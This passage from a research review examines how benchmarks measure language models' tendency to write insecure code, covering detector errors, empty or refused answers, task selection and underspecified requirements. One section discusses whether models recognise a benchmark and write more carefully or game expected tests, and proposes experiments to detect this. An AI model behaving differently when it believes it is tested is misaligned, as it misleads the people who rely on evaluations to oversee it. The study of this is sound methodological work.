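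The fine-tuning examples, however, were secure completions of the same ten programs used for testing. One program needs a registration function that hashes a password, and GPT-4.1 sometimes used a salted but fast SHA-256 hash. After training on several secure versions of that function, a model could succeed by copying one. The result shows that the training worked on these programs, but it can't show what the models knew beforehand.

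The prompting result is more useful for that purpose because the models wrote the instructions themselves. For the four models that received both treatments, prompting reduced the share of vulnerable samples in Python by 73%, close to the 80% from fine-tuning. In Java, prompting reduced it by 20% and fine-tuning by 41%. The models could therefore avoid many of the Python flaws without being shown the answers. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues scanned the code but didn't run functional tests, so some of the apparent fixes may have broken the program. Other fixes created new flaws, as when several models added input checks that used inefficient regular expressions, the same kind of risk that returned in the newest flagship models.

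Researchers can separate teaching from elicitation by testing for a weakness that the training never covered. If a model trained only on password hashing also begins to protect its database queries, it must already have known the syntax of a safe query, because the training cannot have taught it. GoodVibe does not include such a test, because its training and test questions come from the same dataset. The share of safe responses also rose in Swift, from 27.3% to 53.6%, and in Go, from 40.1% to 54.0%, but the researchers appear to have trained on examples in those languages too.

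### SecureVibe: training an agent to plan and test

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, tested weaknesses absent from the training data. They first compared two agents on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen 3.5 35B, the less secure agent, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the relevant risk. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, tests aimed at the right weakness correlated weakly with more secure code (0.20), while security tests in general correlated weakly with less secure code (−0.19). Harder tasks may prompt more testing, so the negative correlation does not mean that testing does harm, but an agent evidently gains little from security work that misses the actual risk.

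The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples of four kinds: ordinary coding, coding with the weakness named, identifying the risks in a request, and writing a security test. A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, produced the examples, and the researchers kept only those that passed their checks. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen on about as many examples of the two coding tasks alone.

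Two further versions were developed from the one trained on all four tasks. One used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for secure, working code, 0.5 for working but insecure code, and a negative value for code that failed. The other used hints. The model wrote code from an ordinary request, and a second copy of it, which was also given detailed security hints, calculated its own probability of writing each token. Training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, so that the model would behave as if it had the hints.

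The table gives the results on 420 tasks that ask for a small web application from scratch.

| Training | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Two coding tasks | 43.4% | 24.1% | 45% |
| All four tasks | 47.7% | 32.2% | 32% |
| All four, then rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 33% |
| All four, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 30% |

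In the second row, training on secure solutions raised the working rate by 10 points but did not change the insecure share. Replacing some of those solutions with about 200 examples of planning and testing reduced the insecure share to 32%. This fits the idea that noticing the risk was a large part of the difficulty.

The same training improved security much less on tasks in existing projects. On 100 such tasks, 77% of the original model's working code was insecure, and the best trained version reduced this only to 74%. None of the trained versions became worse at writing working code overall. On SWE-bench Verified, a general test of fixing bugs in real projects, the original model solved 60.9% of tasks and the trained versions solved between 63.4% and 65.0%.

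Wang, Peng and colleagues tested unfamiliar weaknesses on 78 SusVibes tasks, each with at least one catalogue number that was absent from the training data. With the version trained with hints, secure, working solutions rose from 6 to 15, and all working solutions rose from 16 to 30. If the secure share of working solutions had not changed, about 11 would have been secure, so better general coding accounts for more than half of the gain in secure solutions. The remaining gain, only about four tasks, suggests that some security skill carried over. However, a new catalogue number can describe a familiar problem. The researchers note that unsafe file uploads, which they count as unseen, resemble the path weaknesses on which they trained the model.

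SecureVibe also used a lot of outside knowledge. MiniMax M2.7 supplied worked solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hints based on each vulnerability and its security tests. Hints that only named the weakness barely helped, so Wang, Peng and colleagues used the most detailed ones, which included attack inputs and the correct response to them. A model that improves after such training may have learned how to recognise an attack as well as when to look for one.

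Reinforcement learning on its own would give cleaner evidence, because a reward contains no worked solution. It can only make the model more likely to write secure code that it already writes at least occasionally. In SecureVibe, reinforcement learning came after training on worked examples and added only 1.7 points to the secure-and-working rate in the table. Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which could have taught the model something new.

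None of these training studies clearly tested a programming language absent from the training data. Login tokens would be a good test, since most working Go programs in the 32-model comparison accepted algorithms they should have refused. Researchers could train a model to restrict the algorithm in JavaScript and then give it the same task in Go. The training would have taught it to look for the danger but not how to use the Go library. If it then wrote the correct Go call, it must have known the call before the training.

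## Whether the scores measure propensity

A vulnerability rate counts what a detector found in the code a model wrote for one set of tasks. Researchers have described such rates as propensities since at least December 2023, when Meta released CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests for language models. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) states that it assesses models' "propensity to generate insecure code". A 2026 review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, uses the same label. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) uses CyberSecEval's scores to check that training had not made the CyberPal 2.0 models' code less secure.

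### What CyberSecEval measured

Bhatt and colleagues began with a detector, a set of 189 rules that search code in eight languages for patterns linked to 50 CWE entries. They ran it over open-source code and turned the matches into tests. In the autocomplete version, the model receives the ten lines before a match, such as a call to `strcpy`, and has to continue the code. In the instruction version, another language model describes the code around the match in English, and the tested model writes code to fit the description. The model passes if the same detector finds nothing in its answer.

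Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, the detector flagged 30% of answers on average. To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand. In that sample, 96% of the flagged answers were insecure (precision), and the detector flagged 79% of the insecure answers (recall). If those figures held for every test, the true average rate of insecure answers would be 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%.

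The 30% is a fair measure of how often these models, given these prompts, produced patterns that the rules cover. It measures propensity only if the models could have written the secure version instead, which Bhatt and colleagues did not test. GPT-4 could probably avoid `strcpy`, but it is less clear what the weaker models could do. A flagged pattern also may not be a flaw. A program can call `strcpy` safely if it has already checked the length, and Bhatt and colleagues state that the detector looks for risky practices rather than specific vulnerabilities.

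Some prompts also gave the model no reason to think about security. *SECODEPLT* (2024), a competing benchmark, used a language model to judge whether CyberSecEval's Python prompts described situations in which the weakness mattered. The judge, which may have made mistakes, accepted 68% of the prompts overall but only 4 of the 30 for CWE-338, the use of predictable random numbers. Predictable numbers are dangerous in a password-reset link but harmless in a program that shuffles quiz questions, so a model that uses an ordinary random number generator for the quiz shows no tendency to write insecure code.

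Bhatt and colleagues also found that better coding models wrote insecure code more often, and speculated that these models had learned more of the insecure practices in their training data. Part of this result may come from how they measured coding ability. They used BLEU to score how closely the wording of each answer matched the original code, which contained the insecure pattern. A model that reproduced the original code exactly would get the best possible BLEU score and fail the security test, so the two scores could move in opposite directions even if skill had no effect on security. The size of this effect is unclear because the insecure pattern may be one line among many.

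### What detectors miss

CyberSecEval's detector was fairly accurate compared with others in the field. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check of code that Copilot wrote for SecurityEval, a benchmark of 130 Python tasks. The analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs, while people who inspected them found it in 73.84%. Some of this gap is probably because SecurityEval includes 75 types of weakness and CodeQL does not have rules for the whole CWE catalogue.

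Analysers also disagree with each other. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, scanned programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote after security training with SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 98.8% of them secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Dai and colleagues then inspected a random sample of 44 programs that another model, Mistral, wrote after training with SVEN, a similar method. Their published counts cover 42 of these, half of which were vulnerable.

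| Judge | Vulnerable programs found, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 | Vulnerability rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 100% |

The same code could therefore support almost any vulnerability rate, depending on the judge. Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts carried no information.

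Inspection by hand has limits too. Dai and colleagues give an example of a flaw that CodeQL missed, in a program that runs a shell script supplied by the caller. They count it as command injection because the program doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the supplied backup script, and if only an administrator can call the function, it is hard to say what the program should have refused. Other flaws are not visible in the source code alone. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) asked models for a C program that stores a password in memory and then clears it. The obvious call to `memset` looks correct, but depending on its settings, a compiler may remove the call because the program never reads that memory again, which leaves the password in memory.

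Detector errors can hide real differences between models, which makes them a bigger problem for comparisons than if they only scaled every score down by the same factor. In Rahman and colleagues' study, static analysers reported the relevant weakness in 15% of the insecure working programs and 12% of the secure ones. At those rates, a model whose working code was 10% insecure would score 12.3%, and one whose working code was 60% insecure would score 13.8%.

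Static analysis can do better with rules written for the tasks at hand. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for particular scenarios. A check of CodeQL's verdicts found one false alarm and two missed flaws. In one of the missed flaws, the program used newly requested memory without checking that the request had succeeded. Security tests avoid much of this guesswork, but they cover only the attacks that someone thought to include.

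### Code that does nothing

A model can improve its security score by writing less. Dai and colleagues found an example with CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards secure code as it writes. They asked a DeepSeek model for a program that creates files. Without CodeGuard+, the program worked but let an attacker write outside the intended folder. With it, the model produced only an import statement and a function header with no body, which counted as secure.

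Dai and colleagues found a similar problem with the DeepSeek model. They inspected programs that had worked but were insecure until one of four security methods made them "secure" but broken. Depending on the method, 60–92% of these programs had simply lost the vulnerable code. Others contained nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

The same problem can reverse the apparent effect of a method. PromSec repeatedly rewrites a prompt after scanning the resulting code. With GPT-3.5, it raised the share of programs that Bandit rated secure from 75% to 85%, which on its own would suggest that the model had become more careful. But the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that was both secure and working, with three analysers judging security, fell from 32% to 24%.

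Dai and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit for function. An insecure program scores zero, and a secure program that passes a share *x* of its functional tests scores

(eˣ − 1) / (e − 1).

A secure program that passes half its tests therefore scores 0.38. That score suits a developer who plans to finish the code, but it measures propensity less well, because the missing code might be where a vulnerability would have appeared. For example, an upload page that never saves the file could pass several tests and would be safe from malicious uploads.

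Refusals cause a similar problem. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) placed insecure instructions in code comments and counted refusals as not vulnerable. That suits a study of an attack, because a refusal means the attack failed, but it can mislead in a study of default behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 45 of 100 ordinary requests and writes insecure programs for 20 of the other 55. Its vulnerability rate is 20% if refusals are counted and 36% if they are excluded. A model that refused nothing and wrote 25 insecure programs would have a rate of 25% either way, so it would look worse than the first model if refusals were counted and better if they were excluded.

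Some studies have good reasons to ignore whether code works. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) examined whether unwanted traits carry over from training, and told the language model judging insecurity that incorrect code was fine. The scores can show whether training changed the trait, but not how often the trained model writes usable insecure code.

### Comparing models on different tasks

Counting only working code excludes empty programs but creates a selection problem, because a more capable model is also scored on the harder tasks it solves. Suppose model A solves 20 easy tasks, 6 of them securely. Model B solves the same 20, 7 of them securely, and also solves 40 harder tasks, 4 of them securely. B's overall secure rate is 18%, compared with 30% for A, even though B wrote secure code more often on the tasks both solved.

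| | Tasks solved | Solved securely | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy tasks | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Model B, the same tasks | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Model B, harder tasks | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Model B, all tasks | 60 | 11 | 18% |

Model B looks worse overall because only 18% of its working code is secure, against 30% of model A's, although B did slightly better on the tasks that both models solved. The insecure share of working code is biased against model B because B also solved tasks that A could not. The secure-and-working rate is biased in B's favor. Over all 60 tasks it is 10% for A and 18% for B, but most of that difference comes from B's greater coding skill.

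The usual remedy is to compare models only on the tasks that both solve. This makes the comparison fair but discards 40 of the 60 tasks, including all the hard ones. On the remaining 20, the two models' results differ by one task, which is no evidence of a real difference. Comparing more models means discarding more tasks. If ten models each solved a random 80% of the tasks, all ten would solve only about 11% of them. The real overlap would be larger, because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but it would still consist mostly of easy tasks. A statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty can use all the data, but it usually assumes that the difference between two models is the same on easy and hard tasks.

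Looking only at working code can distort the result even on a single task. Suppose a model tries to use bcrypt in eight of ten attempts but gets the call wrong every time, and writes a working SHA-256 version in the other two. All of its working code is insecure, yet it chose the secure method 80% of the time. Comparing shared tasks doesn't correct this error. The evaluator has to examine the broken programs, or supply the correct call and see which method the model uses.

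If a model solves no tasks for a given weakness, the insecure share of its working code is undefined for that weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues mark such cases instead of assigning them a number. An evaluator who left them out of an average without saying so could make a weak model look secure, because the score would exclude the weaknesses that were hardest for it.

### When the task matters more than the model

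Rahman and colleagues estimated that the task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model for 6%. Replacing the tasks in a benchmark can therefore change a score more than replacing the model.

The 6% figure depends on the study's mix of models and tasks. Most of the models were open-weight, and the two frontier models attempted few of the tasks. In a study that ran both weak and strong models on every task, the choice of model would probably matter more.

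*SecReason* (2026) tested six reasoning models on two benchmarks. The share of insecure code ranged from 13% to 36% on CWEval and from 43% to 61% on SecCodeBench. Each model's share was 25 to 35 points higher on SecCodeBench, but the models ranked in roughly the same order on both. A comparison between models can therefore hold across benchmarks even when the shares change. A claim that a model writes insecure code 20% of the time means little unless we know which tasks it was given.

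Because tasks differ so much, extra attempts at the same tasks add little information about other tasks. With *T* tasks and *m* attempts at each, the number of independent results that would be equally informative is about

*Tm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of variation that lies between tasks. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, each model wrote 11,900 programs for 119 tasks. If ρ were 0.57 for a single model, those programs would be worth about 207 independent results, compared with 119 from one attempt per task. Many attempts are still useful for studying a particular task. Comparing two models on the same tasks also helps, because much of the variation between tasks then cancels out.

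### Requirements that the request leaves out

Some tasks have high failure rates because their security tests enforce rules that the prompt doesn't mention. In 98% of Rahman and colleagues' tasks on CWE-770, which covers programs that allocate resources without a limit, the security test enforces a limit that the prompt never states. For example, a user might request a function that repeats text, while the security test requires the function to refuse more than 1,000 repetitions. A model that set the limit at 10,000 would fail, even though it had included a safeguard against unlimited repetition.

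In other cases, the information exists but the model can't see it unless the evaluator supplies it. One *SECODEPLT* task concerns a function that checks the dimensions of photos from Nikon cameras. The original function rejected images with zero width and images that were too large, but it also needed to reject odd widths because of how a separate decompression function works. Nobody could infer that rule from the first function alone. *SECODEPLT* therefore includes the related code in the prompt, since without it the task would test whether the model could guess the rule.

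A test can also favour one secure design over others. In a task from *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), the insecure program loads data with Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data. The secure reference accepts only JSON, a plain text format. A program that checked a cryptographic signature before unpickling could also be safe if only trusted code held the key, but a test that followed the reference too closely would fail it. Rahman and colleagues wrote 16 tasks themselves and, for these, tested observable results, such as whether two hashes of the same password differ, so that any sound method could pass.

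Before treating such failures as evidence of carelessness, an evaluator can add the missing rule to the request. If the model then passes, the original failure is better evidence of an incomplete request than of poor security habits.

### Settings, wording and realism

Technical settings can affect a score without anyone noticing. CWEval originally limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so a model that reasons before answering might have run out of space before finishing the code and appeared less capable than it was. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 for most reasoning models. They ran most models at a temperature of 0.8 but could not do so for GPT-5, which accepts only 1.

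Instructions that accompany the request matter more. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that two Qwen3 models given a system prompt that emphasised safety wrote more secure code than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Their scores on CyberSecEval's tasks were 0.2 to 7.8 points higher. If the other two models didn't receive the same system prompt, this compares system prompts as much as models.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning usually has little effect on average rates, and evaluators can check this by running several versions of each request and reporting the range.

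Researchers choose benchmark tasks that invite mistakes, so even an accurate score doesn't show how often a model writes insecure code in ordinary use. That rate would be an average over the kinds of requests people make, weighted by how common each kind is. If 5% of requests resembled a benchmark on which 30% of programs were insecure, and 1% of programs for all other requests were insecure, the overall rate would be about 2.5%. Researchers can compare two models on risky tasks without knowing this rate, but they need it to make claims about everyday use.

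### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a benchmark might write more carefully than it would for a customer, or it might concentrate on passing the tests it expects. In either case, its behaviour on the benchmark would differ from its default in ordinary use. No published study appears to have measured this for insecure code, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

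Researchers could test whether a model's caution depends on the setting by presenting the same request twice, once as a bare benchmark item and once as part of an ordinary-looking project. Both versions would need to contain the same relevant information, because a real project also shows the model how its code will be used. A third version could tell the model that it is taking a test without saying what the test is about, since mentioning security would remind it to write secure code. If the functional pass rate stayed the same and the security pass rate changed, the model would probably be adjusting its caution to the setting.

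Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would be weaker evidence. In *SecReason*, 17% to 67% of the reasoning traces behind insecure CWEval programs contained security terms, depending on the model. A model can therefore mention security and still write insecure code, and remarks about being tested could likewise have little effect on the code. *SecReason* also had to exclude GPT and Gemini models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning.

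Memorisation is a separate problem, because a model can reproduce a solution from its training data without recognising that it is being tested. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that memorising CWEval tasks could not explain the weaknesses that remain in newer models.

### The "iceberg" position and a reply

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* that flawed evaluations undermine much of the reported progress in the field. They examine five methods for making models write secure code, including SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+. Their main objections are that researchers use cooperative prompts, test security and function on different datasets, trust static analysers, and compare results from incompatible benchmarks. They also raise the risks of memorised test data and of generalising from small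 models to large ones. They cite the CodeGuard+ study, in which SVEN had a security rate of 71.91% but a secure-and-working rate of only 29.14%.

The case for joint testing is strong, and Dai and colleagues' empty programs support it, but other parts of the argument are less convincing. Tessa and colleagues call 29.14% an upper bound because more analysers would find more flaws. More analysers would also raise more false alarms, so the score could fall below the true rate. They describe analysers as matching patterns in syntax, yet they attribute one of CodeQL's misses to an error in following data through the program, which goes beyond matching syntax. The example itself is sound. A program unpickled a login token that an attacker could control, and Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it but CodeQL reported nothing.

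Their evidence on rewording is also modest. When they rephrased a request for a command that looks up a user, SafeCoder's security rate fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they acknowledge shows only minor sensitivity. The new version was not quite equivalent, because it explicitly asked for a shell command and named Python's `subprocess` module.

A more basic reply is that a propensity is a frequency under stated conditions, and an average over ordinary requests is the right way to measure one. A model that writes insecure code for 5% of ordinary requests has a different default from one that does so for 50%, even if an attacker can make both fail. Tessa and colleagues treat security as a worst-case property, so a system that fails under hostile prompts is not secure. That is the right standard for deciding whether to rely on a model without other safeguards, but it does not measure how often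 the model writes insecure code in ordinary use.

A study can avoid several of the pitfalls and still find improvement. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the same programs to test both function and security, and found that the newest flagship in every family wrote secure, working code more often than the first. They studied successive models rather than the five methods that Tessa and colleagues criticise, so their result doesn't support the claims made for those methods.

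### What a propensity claim needs

To claim that a model has a propensity to write insecure code, an evaluator has to show that the model can write secure code for the same tasks. One way is to run each task ten times with a generic security reminder and keep the tasks on which the model writes secure, working code at least eight times. The evaluator then runs those tasks by default, with ordinary requests that don't mention security. The evaluator should not use the default runs to choose the tasks, because keeping tasks that the model happened to solve securely in those runs would understate its propensity to write insecure code.

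Suppose 60 tasks qualify and the evaluator makes ten default attempts at each. Of the 600 answers, 330 work and are secure, 210 work but are insecure, 45 are broken and 15 are refusals. The evaluator can then say that the model wrote working but insecure code in 35% of default attempts at tasks that it usually completed securely after a reminder. The claim doesn't cover tasks that didn't qualify.

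Shahid and colleagues used a simple version of this comparison. They gave ten models the same 84 requests under two system prompts, one describing a helpful assistant and the other an assistant that is good at writing secure code. Comparing the results can reveal a default habit, but the team judged the code only with static analysers. An improvement could therefore mean that the models wrote less code, or code that no longer worked.

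The table lists what a report should include and the error that each item helps readers to catch.

| What to report | Error it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Results for each task by default, with a reminder and with an exact hint | Mistaking an inability for a tendency |
| Separate counts of secure, insecure, broken and refused answers | Giving credit for empty code or refusals |
| A hand-checked sample of each model's code, both flagged and unflagged | Mistaking detector errors for differences between models |
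| Results on all tasks and on the tasks that both models solve | Penalising a model for solving harder tasks |
| The source of each security requirement | Treating a reasonable guess as carelessness |
| Exact prompts, rewordings, model versions, tools and settings | Presenting the effect of one set-up as a general habit |
| Margins of error that treat tasks, not programs, as the sample | Overstating certainty by repeating the same tasks |

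A claim about excessive caution would also require tasks on which extra defences do harm, as in the two-sided model of propensity. A claim about everyday use would require a sample of real requests, weighted by how often people make them. Without the comparison between default and reminded runs, the score is more accurately called a "vulnerability rate on these tasks".
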